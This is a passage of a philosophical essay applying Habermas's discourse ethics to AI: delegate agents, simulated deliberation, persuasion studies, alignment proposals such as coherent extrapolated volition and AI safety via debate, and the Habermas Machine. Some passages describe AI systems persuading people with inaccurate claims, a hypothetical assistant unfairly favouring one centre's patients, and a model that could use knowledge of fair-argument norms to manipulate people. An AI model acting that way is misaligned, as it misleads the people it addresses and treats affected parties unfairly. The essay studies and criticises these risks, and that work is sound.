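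Monti is more hopeful about the same systems in his 2024 article. He describes models as authors that can contribute original text to a discussion, and suggests that they could help people with disabilities or little training in rhetoric. Such help would be useful to patients whose testimony a panel tends to overlook. Monti also wants people to disclose which texts come from an AI system and to answer for the claims in them. If the man reads out a statement that a model drafted, he is therefore responsible for its claims.

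### The case for models as speakers

The philosopher Constant Bonard thinks that arguments from how models work are less conclusive than they seem. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (Bonard, 2024) starts from Paul Grice's theory that communication requires people to recognise one another's openly displayed intentions. If someone asks whether Joe brought beer and is told "He forgot his wallet", she can infer that Joe did not bring any, although the speaker did not say so.

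Bonard proposes that researchers specify which mental capacities are sufficient for human communication, design behavioural tests for each, and then adapt the tests to AI systems. Human-like results would be evidence of genuine communication even if nobody understood the system's internal workings, just as we judge other people by their behaviour without examining their brains.

Bonard also identifies a gap in arguments from origins. Even if children must know something about objects and people before they can learn a language, other language learners may not need to, because a model might acquire the same knowledge during training. Similarly, a program trained only to predict text may come to track what writers intend, since that helps it predict. Bonard does not claim that this happens. He also warns against the opposite error, citing ELIZA, a simple 1960s program whose users felt understood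 when it turned their own sentences into questions.

The strongest evidence on this side comes from Henselmans and colleagues, who questioned each model about its own arguments. If a model had appealed to an established rule, for instance, they asked whether the rule applied and whether the case might be an exception. All nine models defended their reasoning well above the minimum on every criterion. Speakers in a discourse have to defend their reasoning in a very similar way. However, two of the nine models scored all the answers, including their own, and the researchers reviewed the cases where these two disagreed. None of the people the verdicts would affect took part.

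Even if models passed all of Bonard's tests, their agreement to the kidney rule would not count under (D), which requires the agreement of those affected. The rule does not affect models, however well they communicate, because they do not need kidneys. Their arguments may still deserve an answer, since Habermas wanted people to judge arguments by their content. Their agreement would count if they had interests of their own that a rule could harm, but communicating successfully does not by itself show that they have such interests.

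### Digital representatives

A model might still help by saying "yes" or "no" on behalf of somebody whose answer does count. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, work they first presented in 2023, made this idea precise:

1. They describe a collective decision as a series of interactions between a group and a mechanism, meaning whatever procedure turns people's contributions into a result.
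2. They replace a member of the group with a language model that simulates that person's behaviour.
3. They count the model as a representative if the mechanism then yields an equivalent outcome.
4. They fine-tune models, that is, train them further for this purpose, and test them in a task where people with different views look for a consensus.

The researchers conclude that such training is feasible. Their standard suits an organiser who wants reliable results, but it can allow individuals to be misrepresented. Suppose nine people vote on a kidney rule and it wins seven to two. If a representative wrongly switches one supporter's vote, the rule still wins six to three, but that supporter has been misrepresented. A person could also object that the model got his vote right for reasons he finds insulting.

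### Habermolt

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public website where AI agents deliberate for absent users. The agents are language models that can act on a platform without step-by-step instructions. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations.

The agent first interviews its user and stores what it learns as a free-text memory. It checks the open deliberations at intervals the user has set and joins those it judges it has enough in memory to take part in. It writes an opinion in the user's name, may propose a statement for the whole group, and ranks the statements from all the agents. Users can also send their agent to a particular deliberation, and it then interviews them about that topic before joining.

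The platform picks a winner with the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. If the majorities form a cycle, like the one among the surgeon, the nurse and the patient, the method gives precedence to the stronger majorities. When somebody adds a statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents revise it. Until then, the result includes opinions about a statement that neither the users nor their agents have considered. Users can edit everything, and a weekly email shows them one recent action that another model has judged likely to misrepresent them.

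Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with the same phrase. Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who choose to give one may have more unusual views. Still, the pattern suggests that the models often wrote what they would have written for anybody.

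The researchers tested the group statements by comparing the platform's method with nine others. Statements that agents' profiles seemed to support tended to be vague, while statements specific enough for a policymaker to use tended to lose support. But two language models judged this support, and no user said which statement represented them. The two judges also disagreed sharply. When a single model wrote a statement under instructions to be specific, one judge preferred it to the ordinary version in 26 per cent of the clear comparisons and the other in 87 per cent.

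The correction system worked, but few people used it. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform, 8 had revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but some may not have read the opinions and so could not object to them. Correcting an agent's memory doesn't change what it has already submitted, so an agent that takes part in many deliberations can leave the same mistake in all of them. If the 60-year-old man's agent had told ten hospital committees that he mainly wanted credit for waiting, he would have to find and correct each statement himself.

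### How models portray groups

Researchers can also ask a model to speak as a typical member of a group, such as an older dialysis patient. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025) compared such answers with those of real people and found that models often sounded more like outsiders describing a group than like its members. The models also made members of a group seem more alike than they are. Young would have recognised this problem, since she insisted that people in the same social position disagree about almost everything. Developers have since replaced the models tested in the study.

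Simulated panels on medical questions also carry a risk of invented evidence. *Simulating Ethics* (2025) describes debates between model-generated characters with different ethical outlooks. The characters expressed views broadly in line with the literature but attributed some of them inaccurately. The study ran only two debates, so it does not show how often this happens. A committee member who had never met the patients could still easily mistake such a debate for a record of what people think.

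### When models deliberate with one another

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports the largest of these tests. Groups of five agents discussed topics from twelve real citizens' assemblies in two rounds. The study tested eleven set-ups, built from models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, under three sets of instructions, one of which skipped the discussion. It ran each combination of topic, set-up and instructions five times, for a total of 1,980 runs.

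On AQuA, the automated index of discussion quality, the models' discussions scored 2.94 out of 4 and a human comparison group 2.98. By this measure their manners and justifications were about as good as people's. Flechtner then used the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures something close to the meta-consensus of Dryzek and Niemeyer. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as "long waiting creates a claim", and rank several policies. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate how strongly their ratings correlate and how strongly their rankings do. The index falls as these two numbers move apart:

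index = 1 − 2 × average gap between the two correlations

In an invented example, the man and the woman rate the considerations fairly similarly (a correlation of 0.6) but rank five kidney rules differently (−0.2). The gap is 0.8, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. After a discussion, the correlations are 0.3 for the considerations and 0.1 for the rules, so the gap falls to 0.2 and the index rises to 0.6. They agree less about the considerations than before, but their level of agreement on the rules is now closer to their level of agreement on the considerations.

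In the human assemblies, discussion raised the index by about 0.10. Models with detailed instructions about good deliberation gained about 0.03, a result that was no longer statistically significant under a stricter correction. They did best on a local question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and got worse on contested ones such as begging in Uppsala, Sweden. The models' views started only about a third as far apart as people's and moved slightly further apart during discussion, while people's views moved closer together.

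Flechtner tried to add the missing diversity by giving agents value profiles drawn from real participants' answers. The agents' views then started further apart than people's, but the index did not improve. People had mostly brought their policy preferences closer together. The agents came to agree more on considerations but did not change their preferences, which looks more like finding reasons for a fixed position than being persuaded. This was a pilot with 60 discussions on three topics, so it supports no firm conclusion.

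The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models, because citizens' assemblies give their members much more than two rounds of discussion. Developers have also released stronger models since. Flechtner also reports a study that compared single models with people on the same index and found that 31 of 54 models performed about as well as people on average. The results still count strongly against treating a polite, well-argued exchange between models as evidence of what a divided public would conclude. For example, a simulated kidney panel might produce excellent minutes even if no one had defended the 60-year-old man's position.

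### Out-arguing the experts

A different problem arises when models argue with people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In most of these, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with an AI system or a human persuader without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted about something non-political. The team first released the results in June under a slightly different title and later added a follow-up survey.

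The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many returned later after coaching that let them practise against the AI systems that had beaten them.

| Persuaders | Shift compared with control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
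|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control, the AI system raised donations by 21.3 per cent of the bonus, and fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised them by 6.6 per cent.

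The AI systems wrote almost 300 words per message with hardly any delay, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the systems to roughly human length and speed, the systems' advantage over the debaters disappeared. This result fits rather well with Habermas's demand for equal chances to speak. Equal turns do not give people equal chances if one side can make 37 checkable claims in a conversation and the other only a fraction of that.

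The finding that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones is worse for the hope that the better argument will win on its merits. Across the groups and systems, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very closely, and more closely than the number of accurate claims did. Participants felt that they were learning, but their sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they were told was false.

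Habermas can answer that these conversations were not discourses. The persuaders were told to move people towards a fixed position, which is strategic action, and participants had about 15 minutes and no help checking the claims. He never predicted that truth would win under such conditions. But the conversations felt like argument to the participants, because nobody threatened them, they could answer back, and they believed they had heard good reasons. A patient who reports that an AI system has convinced her of the life-years rule therefore gives the committee little evidence that the rule is right, even if she was free to disagree.

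Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline is reassuring for a single conversation, but less so for a hearing that ends in a vote the same afternoon. A committee could limit the length of submissions, require every side to list its factual claims for checking, and give people a night to consider them before deciding.

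### Delegation and the citizen's time

Even if digital representatives became accurate and nobody used AI systems to manipulate anyone, one objection would remain. Citizens are supposed to learn from deliberating what others need and where their own views are weak. If the man of 60 sends an agent, the agent's text may improve while he learns nothing. Low and colleagues acknowledge that deliberation is meant to change people's preferences and that Habermolt leaves most of this to agents. A user might change his mind after reading the winning statement, but the platform cannot yet detect whether this happens.

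People who favour delegation reply that without it, those affected by a decision usually have no say. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes a tenants' committee deciding on a rent increase while most tenants are absent. Nobody can attend every meeting that affects them, and people already rely on neighbours or associations to speak for them. The man on dialysis might attend one hearing a year about kidneys and send an agent to the meetings on transport, pharmacy hours and clinic closures.

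This reply is persuasive where he would otherwise have had no say, but much weaker if the authority uses his agent as a reason not to invite him or counts the agent's "yes" as his consent. A patients' association that speaks for him can also report back what the other side said and ask whether he still holds his view. An agent could do the same if its designers made it return to him with the best objection it had met. He would then spend ten minutes on the argument instead of an afternoon, and still give his own answer.

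## Alignment proposals that appeal to idealized agreement

Some alignment proposals would have an AI system, or its designers, work out what everyone would agree to under better conditions, whereas an agent that brings a person the best objection to their view still leaves the answer to that person. These proposals and discourse ethics both respond to the risk that whoever builds a powerful system might impose their own values on everyone else. They differ over who takes part, what they idealize, whether people actually talk to each other, what counts as agreement, and what happens if people don't agree.

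### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, asked in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) what goal people should give an AI system far more capable than themselves. He distrusted any short list of moral principles because the programmers might get the list wrong and leave no way to correct it. He proposed that the system should instead find out what humanity would want it to do.

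He starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A. His "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known. For humanity as a whole, the system would predict our wishes under these conditions:

- We knew more. The system corrects factual mistakes like Fred's.
- We thought faster. It works out what we would prefer after longer or cleverer thought.
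- We were more the people we wished we were. If Fred wants to kill a man out of hatred but hopes to become someone who hates nobody, the hope counts for more.
- We "had grown up farther together". It predicts how people would change through contact with one another.
- The predictions converge. Where our future depends on decisions we have not yet made, the system keeps the options open.
- Our wishes cohere. It acts on wishes that many people hold firmly and few firmly oppose.
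- It extrapolates and interprets as we would wish. It ignores desires we would not want it to count, and may rewrite or replace its own procedure.

The clause about growing up together comes closest to Habermas. Yudkowsky did not want the system to model the person each of us would become by making decisions alone in a padded cell. A surgeon who tests the life-years rule by herself, as Kant's method allows, is in roughly that position. But the clause covers every kind of social influence, whereas in a discourse only reasons are meant to decide. Yudkowsky hoped the model would include the forces that make people nicer, and thought it might leave out others, such as trashy television. In his model, the man of 60 might grow more generous because of the company he kept, and give up his claim to a kidney without hearing an argument for it.

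The system only predicts this growing up, which never takes place. Yudkowsky saw that such predictions are dangerous when people make them about one another. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to know Fred's real will. He used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as he is now, and thought people should keep to short distances when they act for one another. He believed different precautions apply to an AI system, which could predict far better and would lack our evolved tendency to meddle.

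Discourse ethics makes no such exception. Suppose the system has concluded that a wiser version of the man would accept the life-years rule. The man would want to know why. But Yudkowsky guessed that a system that argued with people or showed them its reasoning would harm them, because they would stop developing their own philosophies. He wanted a system that would "shut up and help". The evidence that AI systems out-argue expert debaters makes his worry more reasonable than it may have seemed in 2004. Still, if the man never hears the system's reasons, he cannot point out that it has misunderstood him.

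### When the wishes do not cohere

Yudkowsky did not assume that humanity's wishes would agree. In his account, coherence depends on how strongly and consistently people hold a wish as well as on how many hold it, so a firm preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might block a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. The system should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and it should "listen carefully for 'no'". If the predictions became too chaotic, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess.

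The proposal therefore needs one of the four claims about consensus, the prediction that people would agree, only in order to be useful. If the prediction is false, the system is supposed to do nothing. This precaution is sensible if the system can tell real coherence from an artefact of its own model. It might fail to do so by making different people sound alike, as the simulated panels did.

Yudkowsky then partly withdraws these rules, reporting that he changed his mind within two days of writing them. He had come to see coherent extrapolated volition as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for working out what procedure humanity would want next. If replacing it required very broad agreement, the programmers' first design might last forever, so he wanted a strong enough majority to be able to rewrite the rules.

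Yudkowsky considered a case in which the extrapolated wishes of 80 per cent of humanity form one coherent group, those of the other 20 per cent form another, and the larger group votes to disenfranchise the smaller. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to rule it out with a bill of rights, because programmers who fixed the outcome in advance would be taking over the world. They could only abandon the project before the system was irrevocably in motion, or appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and accept or reject it as a whole.

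(U) would rule out this result, since the 20 per cent could not freely accept it. Yudkowsky might answer that our horror at the outcome is a human judgement, which the system would take into account when it extrapolates our wishes. But that protects the minority only if enough people share the horror. Yudkowsky also wrote that coherent extrapolated volition has "no moral authority" and that anyone who disagrees with it may go on disagreeing. It is a procedure for choosing what a machine does, whereas (U) is supposed to say what makes a norm valid.

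### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill would have people do the thinking themselves. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposed that humanity should first bring the risk of its own destruction under control and then take time, perhaps centuries, to work out what kind of future would be best. He called this period the long reflection. Moral philosophy would be central to it, along with other disciplines that can establish which futures are possible. People could act before the discussion was finished, but they would need to be confident about the broad shape of their aims before each irreversible step.

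In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill similarly described a stable world, safe from catastrophe, in which people can debate what a good life and a flourishing society would be. He put more weight on maintaining many cultures and political experiments so that better ideas can spread. He also noted the paradox that people may have to make some institutions permanent, such as those that protect free debate, to prevent anyone from permanently setting the world's values.

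The long reflection idealizes people's circumstances more than the people themselves. They have safety and time but still have to persuade one another, which makes it the closest of these proposals to a discourse without a deadline. However, the participants would change if the debate lasted centuries. Everyone now waiting for a kidney would be dead before it ended, and their descendants might reach agreement partly because the people who disagreed were no longer there.

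*time to think about asi constitutions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses coherent extrapolated volition and the long reflection together, and objects that the first makes "rather strong assumptions about convergence and coherence". The objection also applies to the long reflection if people are supposed to wait for a shared answer, but much less if they only have to avoid irreversible mistakes while they argue. MacAskill has become more doubtful that people would agree. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse questioned whether most people would come to want the same good future, and considered how far bargains between groups with different values could make up for a lack of agreement.

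### Fair principles instead of true ones

Contractualists base moral principles on what people could agree to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued that the main task is to find fair principles that people with widely different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to discover the true ones. He considered three ways of finding them: looking for values that different cultures already share, such as human rights; asking what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance; and combining people's actual views by voting or a similar method. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) continues this approach and bases an assistant's principles on "a fair process of social deliberation".

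Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, turn the idea into an account of alignment. They criticise two familiar targets for AI systems: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and that both rest on the wrong kind of justification because they give too little weight to the need to justify a system's actions to the people affected. They propose instead that a system should be aligned with the principles a fair process would produce, which may vary with the setting.

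Suppose a transplant centre uses an AI assistant to prepare its patients' files for the allocation committee. The assistant does what the centre intends, tells no lies and harms nobody directly. But it puts far more effort into the centre's own patients than the committee's rules were designed for, so patients elsewhere fall behind. This assistant is misaligned if alignment means treating everyone's claims fairly, even though little has gone wrong by the familiar standards of following the user's intent and being honest and harmless.

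This resembles (D), since both require a justification that the affected people could accept. But a fair process may end in a vote, so Gabriel and Keeling do not need everyone to reach the same conclusion for reasons each finds convincing. They do need enough agreement about which processes are fair. McCarthy's difficulty arises again here, because someone who loses the vote may think fairness required something else.

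Even when a fair process has produced the principles, someone still has to apply them. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi 2026) draws on earlier work by Buyl and colleagues, who examined the judgements that developers use to train models. In many of the cases, the stated principles conflicted or did not decide the matter, so the person or model labelling the answers had to use discretion. If citizens have fairly agreed that a medical chatbot should be honest and kind, an annotator they did not choose may still decide how bluntly it tells a patient that he is unlikely to get a kidney. Habermas's discourses of application are meant for such decisions, but a label that records only which answer was better gives no reasons that the patient could discuss.

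### Resource-rational contractualism

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) define a contract as an agreement that self-interested people join freely, without deception, manipulation or coercion, because each expects to do better than without it. Ideally, rational parties with perfect information and unlimited time would negotiate the terms. Since this almost never happens, the paper argues that an AI system should approximate the agreement such parties would reach, as accurately as the case warrants.

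One way to make the ideal precise comes from the mathematician John Nash. For each arrangement, one calculates how much everyone gains compared with having no agreement, and multiplies the gains:

mutual benefit = (gain of person 1) × (gain of person 2) × … × (gain of person N)

The best arrangement has the largest product. With a single kidney, the woman of 35 would gain 15 years and the man of 60 would gain 8. If the committee may hold a lottery, and neither gets a kidney unless they agree, the results are:

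| Arrangement | Her expected gain | His expected gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gets the kidney | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Lottery, 80% to her | 12 | 1.6 | 19.2 |
| Lottery, 50% each | 7.5 | 4 | 30 |
| He gets the kidney | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The even lottery wins, and it would also win if she stood to gain 30 years, because that would double every product in the table. The method therefore gives a definite answer where (U) left several options open, but that answer does not depend on how many more years she would gain.

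The answer also depends on what happens without an agreement. Suppose that without one she would have a 60 per cent chance of getting the kidney, he would have a 20 per cent chance, and otherwise it would spoil. They have only the remaining 20 per cent to bargain over, and the product of their gains is largest when they split it equally, so she ends up with 70 per cent and he with 30. She gets the larger share because her position was stronger from the start, not because she gave him a new reason, and Habermas would call the result a compromise.

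Levine and colleagues say that much of their account would still hold under a different measure, such as Scanlon's test of what nobody could reasonably reject. Two members of the team, Gabriel and Franklin, have since proposed a change of this sort in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, with a version centred on impartial deliberation. That would bring the account nearer to discourse ethics, because an impartial person would not treat the woman's better fallback as a reason to give her more.

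The "resource-rational" part concerns how much effort to spend. The system can bring the affected people together, simulate their negotiation, or apply a rule that stands in for earlier agreements. It should choose the method whose expected mutual benefit most exceeds the effort required. Real negotiation is especially important for new problems that involve several parties and need a definite settlement. Rules take little effort and work well in ordinary cases. In one example from the paper, a town forbids noise after 10 p.m., but everyone within earshot of a New Year's Eve party has been invited and has consented. A system that treated the rule as a substitute for the neighbours' agreement would allow the party.

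Subtracting the cost from the product is difficult because they have different units. For two patients, the product is in years squared, and a third patient would add another factor of years, while the cost is in money or computing time. Somebody has to decide how much one is worth in terms of the other, and that decision determines when the patients are heard and when a simulation is enough.

The researchers also tested whether instructions could make language models reason in these ways. The main set had 240 cases. In the easy half, following the usual rule was also best for everyone. In the hard half, everyone would benefit if the system broke a rule, for instance by opening a colleague's protected file when it could not reach her. Models that followed rules used few words but did badly on the hard cases. Models that simulated a negotiation were almost always right but used the most words.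 Models told to choose between the two methods fell in between on both accuracy and word count, and the smallest model gained the most from having the choice.

"Right" here means that a model gave the answer the researchers had assigned by asking what a simulated bargain would produce. The experiment shows that models can follow the method, at least on cases built for it, but it cannot show that the invented colleague would have agreed. Henselmans and colleagues cite this proposal as an example of the "soft" version of Habermas's programme.

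### Ideals for what a chatbot says

The proposals so far use agreement to choose a system's goals or principles. In *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022) instead ask how a chatbot should talk. They thought developers had concentrated on removing harmful output, one kind at a time, without saying what good speech would be. They propose "discursive ideals" that depend on the conversation's purpose. The aim of scientific talk is knowledge, so it needs evidence and consistency. In creative talk, speakers can ignore the facts and break rules to surprise. Democratic talk has to help people who disagree live and work together, so it requires civility, honesty about one's opinions and a willingness to justify oneself.

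They turn to Habermas for a stronger account of democratic talk. They list his four presuppositions and write that designers can approximate these virtues in language technologies, though they also acknowledge critics, including Mouffe. They do not treat the chatbot as a participant with rights, so it has no claim to free speech and people need not tolerate opinions it purports to hold. In their view, it should follow the norms of democratic discussion because what it says may affect how citizens come to speak to one another.

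They also sort utterances by what a speaker does with them, and conclude that a chatbot should usually avoid some kinds. If a hospital's chatbot tells the man of 60, "I promise you won't be forgotten", it makes a promise it may lack the memory to keep. If it says "I'm so angry about your wait", it expresses a feeling it may not have. Monti's later doubts about whether a model can vouch for anything support the same advice. This advice is easier to follow than most of what idealized agreement demands. Chatbots' memory has improved since 2022, so the case against promises now depends more on the particular system.

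Civility is a riskier ideal because hierarchical societies have demanded humiliating displays of respect in its name. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel know this, so they want designers to aim at the underlying values of respect, tolerance and consideration. Young would still ask how the chatbot responds to a patient who shouts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel regard the ideals as open to dispute and want the public to help settle what the ideals require. If people cannot agree, the proposal contains no further rule for deciding.

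### Habermas on LessWrong

Since 2024, contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, have proposed building alignment directly on Habermas. The most detailed proposal is *A Habermasian Framework for AI Superalignment*, which its author calls a first draft. "Superalignment" means aligning systems that are more capable than people. The system would have to reach decisions that it could in principle justify to everyone affected in a fair dialogue. The design has four components:

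- Procedural rules: training teaches the system norms of discussion in place of substantive rules such as "never deceive".
- An internal public sphere: several sub-agents with different perspectives debate inside the system.
- Detection of strategic behaviour: the system learns to recognise manipulation and other departures from fair discussion.
- Audit scores: evaluators measure the integrity of its arguments, the range of perspectives it includes and how far it respects users' agency.

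Groups of people would also deliberate with AI systems at several levels, and the results would periodically update the rules.

The framework comes without experiments and leaves the hardest parts of the plan as open questions: how to evaluate whether a decision is justifiable to all affected, how many sub-agents would represent humanity's moral diversity, and how to stop them from settling into a "degenerate consensus". Flechtner's simulated assemblies give some reason to worry about the last problem, because the models' views varied much less than people's. One commenter found the framework too abstract to solve the key problems in alignment and suspected that a language model had helped to write it.

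Other contributors have hoped that a system that took the ideal speech situation as its own standard would also acquire human values, and so would not wipe out humanity. They expect more of the theory than Habermas did, since he came to think that no substantive moral norm follows directly from the rules of argument. Describing a goal also does not make a system pursue it. A model could recite all four presuppositions, recognise every violation, and use this knowledge to manipulate people more effectively.

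### Two methods that only sound similar

In OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", introduced in 2024, developers train a model to reason step by step about a user's request and a set of written policies before it answers. This involves no discussion between people. It may make the model safer and more helpful, but the company has already settled what the policies say. In Habermas's terms, it is closest to one official carefully applying a rule. The people affected could write the policies together, but deliberative alignment does not require this. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, by contrast, gave members of the public some say in a model's principles.

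In AI safety via debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, AI systems argue for competing answers in front of a human judge. Each system is trying to win, so neither is prepared to let the other convince it. The proposers hope that lies will be harder to defend than the truth. Henselmans and colleagues point out that researchers can check this only where they already know the correct answer, and that the usual experiments assign one debater a wrong answer. Questions such as how to allocate kidneys have no known correct answer to check against. Levine and colleagues suggest letting each debater represent a different group of affected people, with a human committee to accept or reject the outcome. That would look more like a discourse, although the groups themselves would still not take part.

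### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who takes part | What it idealizes | Does anyone really talk? | What counts as agreement | If there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discourse ethics | Everyone affected | The conditions of discussion | Yes | All accept the norm for reasons each finds convincing | Keep arguing, bargain fairly or vote provisionally |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Models of all living people | Knowledge, thought, character and shared growth | No | Strong, broad wishes with little strong opposition | Leave options open, call a programmer or shut down |
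| Long reflection | Humanity over generations | Safety and time | Yes | Enough confidence in the broad aim | Delay irreversible steps, perhaps compromise |
| Fair treatment of claims | People with claims on the system | The fairness of the process | It depends on the process | Principles that a fair process produces | The process has to decide, for instance by a vote |
| Resource-rational contractualism | Affected people or models of them | Rationality, information and time | Sometimes | A bargain that benefits each party | Each party keeps its fallback |
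| Discursive ideals | Chatbots and their users | Good conversation in each domain | Yes, with a chatbot | Shared norms of speech | Further public discussion |
| Habermasian framework | Sub-agents, with groups of people | Fair dialogue among all affected | Partly | A decision justifiable to all | An open question |

Only discourse ethics requires each affected person to agree after a real discussion. Most other proposals drop this requirement because humanity cannot meet to set a chatbot's principles. Some instead predict what people would agree to, and the prediction can be wrong about someone who never hears of it. Others rely on a bargain, which can favour the side with better options if talks fail, even when everyone understands the bargain perfectly.

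### Leibo's case against convergence

In the 2025 paper *Societal and Technological Progress as Sewing an Ever-Growing, Ever-Changing, Patchy, and Polychrome Quilt*, Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and his co-authors argue that many people who work on alignment rely on a doubtful assumption, which they call the "axiom of rational convergence". It holds that under ideal conditions, rational people who kept talking would end up with a single ethics. The paper treats this premise as optional. People have disagreed about morality throughout recorded history, and a system built for one supposedly universal morality may provoke resistance and lose the trust of everyone whose values it overlooks.

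The quilt in the title echoes the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing patches together. On this view, societies hold together through norms about what is appropriate in a setting, and people expect disapproval if they break them. Two neighbours can follow the same norm for different reasons, or keep out of each other's way. Leibo and his co-authors therefore want AI systems that respond to context, let communities adapt them, keep adjusting as norms change, and answer to several overlapping authorities instead of one. Like the agonists, they believe disagreement will last, but they aim to manage conflict and are more interested in keeping the peace than in giving conflict a place in politics.

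New Jersey's religious exemption on brain death already works like this, since nobody had to settle which definition of death was correct.

The criticism is strongest against the forum framework, which makes a decision's legitimacy depend on whether it could be justified to everyone. If no single justification could satisfy everyone, the system has no legitimate decision to make. The criticism also partly applies to coherent extrapolated volition. It can handle disagreement by doing nothing, but the more people would still disagree after extrapolation, the less it could do for anyone. How far the criticism applies to the long reflection depends largely on whether the reflection is supposed to end in one shared answer, as Ord's early description suggests, or in a world where people with different answers can live.

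Leibo's criticism mostly does not apply to Gabriel's contractualism, which starts from the fact that people's moral beliefs differ. It needs fair terms between people who disagree, but Leibo's overlapping authorities would need some too. Resource-rational contractualism does not require shared values either, only an arrangement that leaves each party better off. The discursive ideals already vary with the setting, which is close to what Leibo recommends. The criticism affects Habermas's constitutive claim about rightness more than his account of how people should argue.

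Community norms also have a weakness, as kidney allocation shows. A community can have its own rule about noise or its own definition of death, but patients in many communities draw on the same supply of organs, so a rule that favours the young in one place disadvantages older patients elsewhere. People within a community also disagree. A 60-year-old man who lives where almost everyone puts the young first gains nothing from an AI system that has learned the local norm well. He could appeal to another authority with power over the waiting list, if one exists, but he would need a reason that does not depend on what his neighbours consider appropriate.

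## The Habermas Machine: design, trials and critics

The man of 60 cannot wait long for such a reason. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) open *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* with the United States' kidney rules, which they say took 20 years to reform through public consultation. Several of them built the Habermas Machine at Google DeepMind, and they hope AI can make such consultations faster and open them to more people.

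The machine drafts statements that a group is likely to endorse. People write their own opinions and vote on the results, so the machine does not stand in for absent users as Habermolt does. Political theorists have criticized almost everything about it, including its name.

### From five opinions to one statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the machine as a "caucus mediator", which meets each party privately before proposing something that all might accept. The participants never talk to one another. A group, usually of five people, spends about 15 minutes on a question:

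1. Each member has five minutes to write a private opinion. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A reward model, trained on human judgements to predict how much a person will like a text, predicts how each member would rank the 16.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election and keeps the winner. It repeats this process to get several statements.
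5. The members rank those statements themselves, and a real count picks the winner.
6. Each member writes a private critique of the winner.
7. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and the members rank these too.
8. Each member chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

The reward model learned from earlier participants' rankings, which the developers split into pairs. It gives each statement a score for each person, based on that person's written opinion, and the difference between two scores determines how likely the person is to prefer one statement to the other:

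probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean a probability of 50 per cent. If A scores one point more, the probability is 73 per cent. The same statement can score well for the surgeon and badly for the man of 60, because the model also takes each person's opinion as input.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers people's preferences, while some other tools ask for them directly. People vote on the shortlist but never see the statements that lost the simulated election. If the reward model wrongly predicts that older patients will dislike a statement, it can lose before they get to vote on it. This is a realistic worry because Tessler and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that people over 65 were underrepresented in the training data, and that language models may predict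 less accurately for people who write non-standard English. They suggest showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them, and asking a clarifying question when the model is unsure, neither of which the system in the trials did.

### Which statement should win

The developers also had to choose a rule for combining the predictions. Suppose the reward model predicts how strongly each of five people would agree with two statements about allocating kidneys, on a scale from 1 to 7. Under Statement A, years of life would decide every case. Under Statement B, they would decide most cases, but some kidneys would be reserved for the people who have waited longest.

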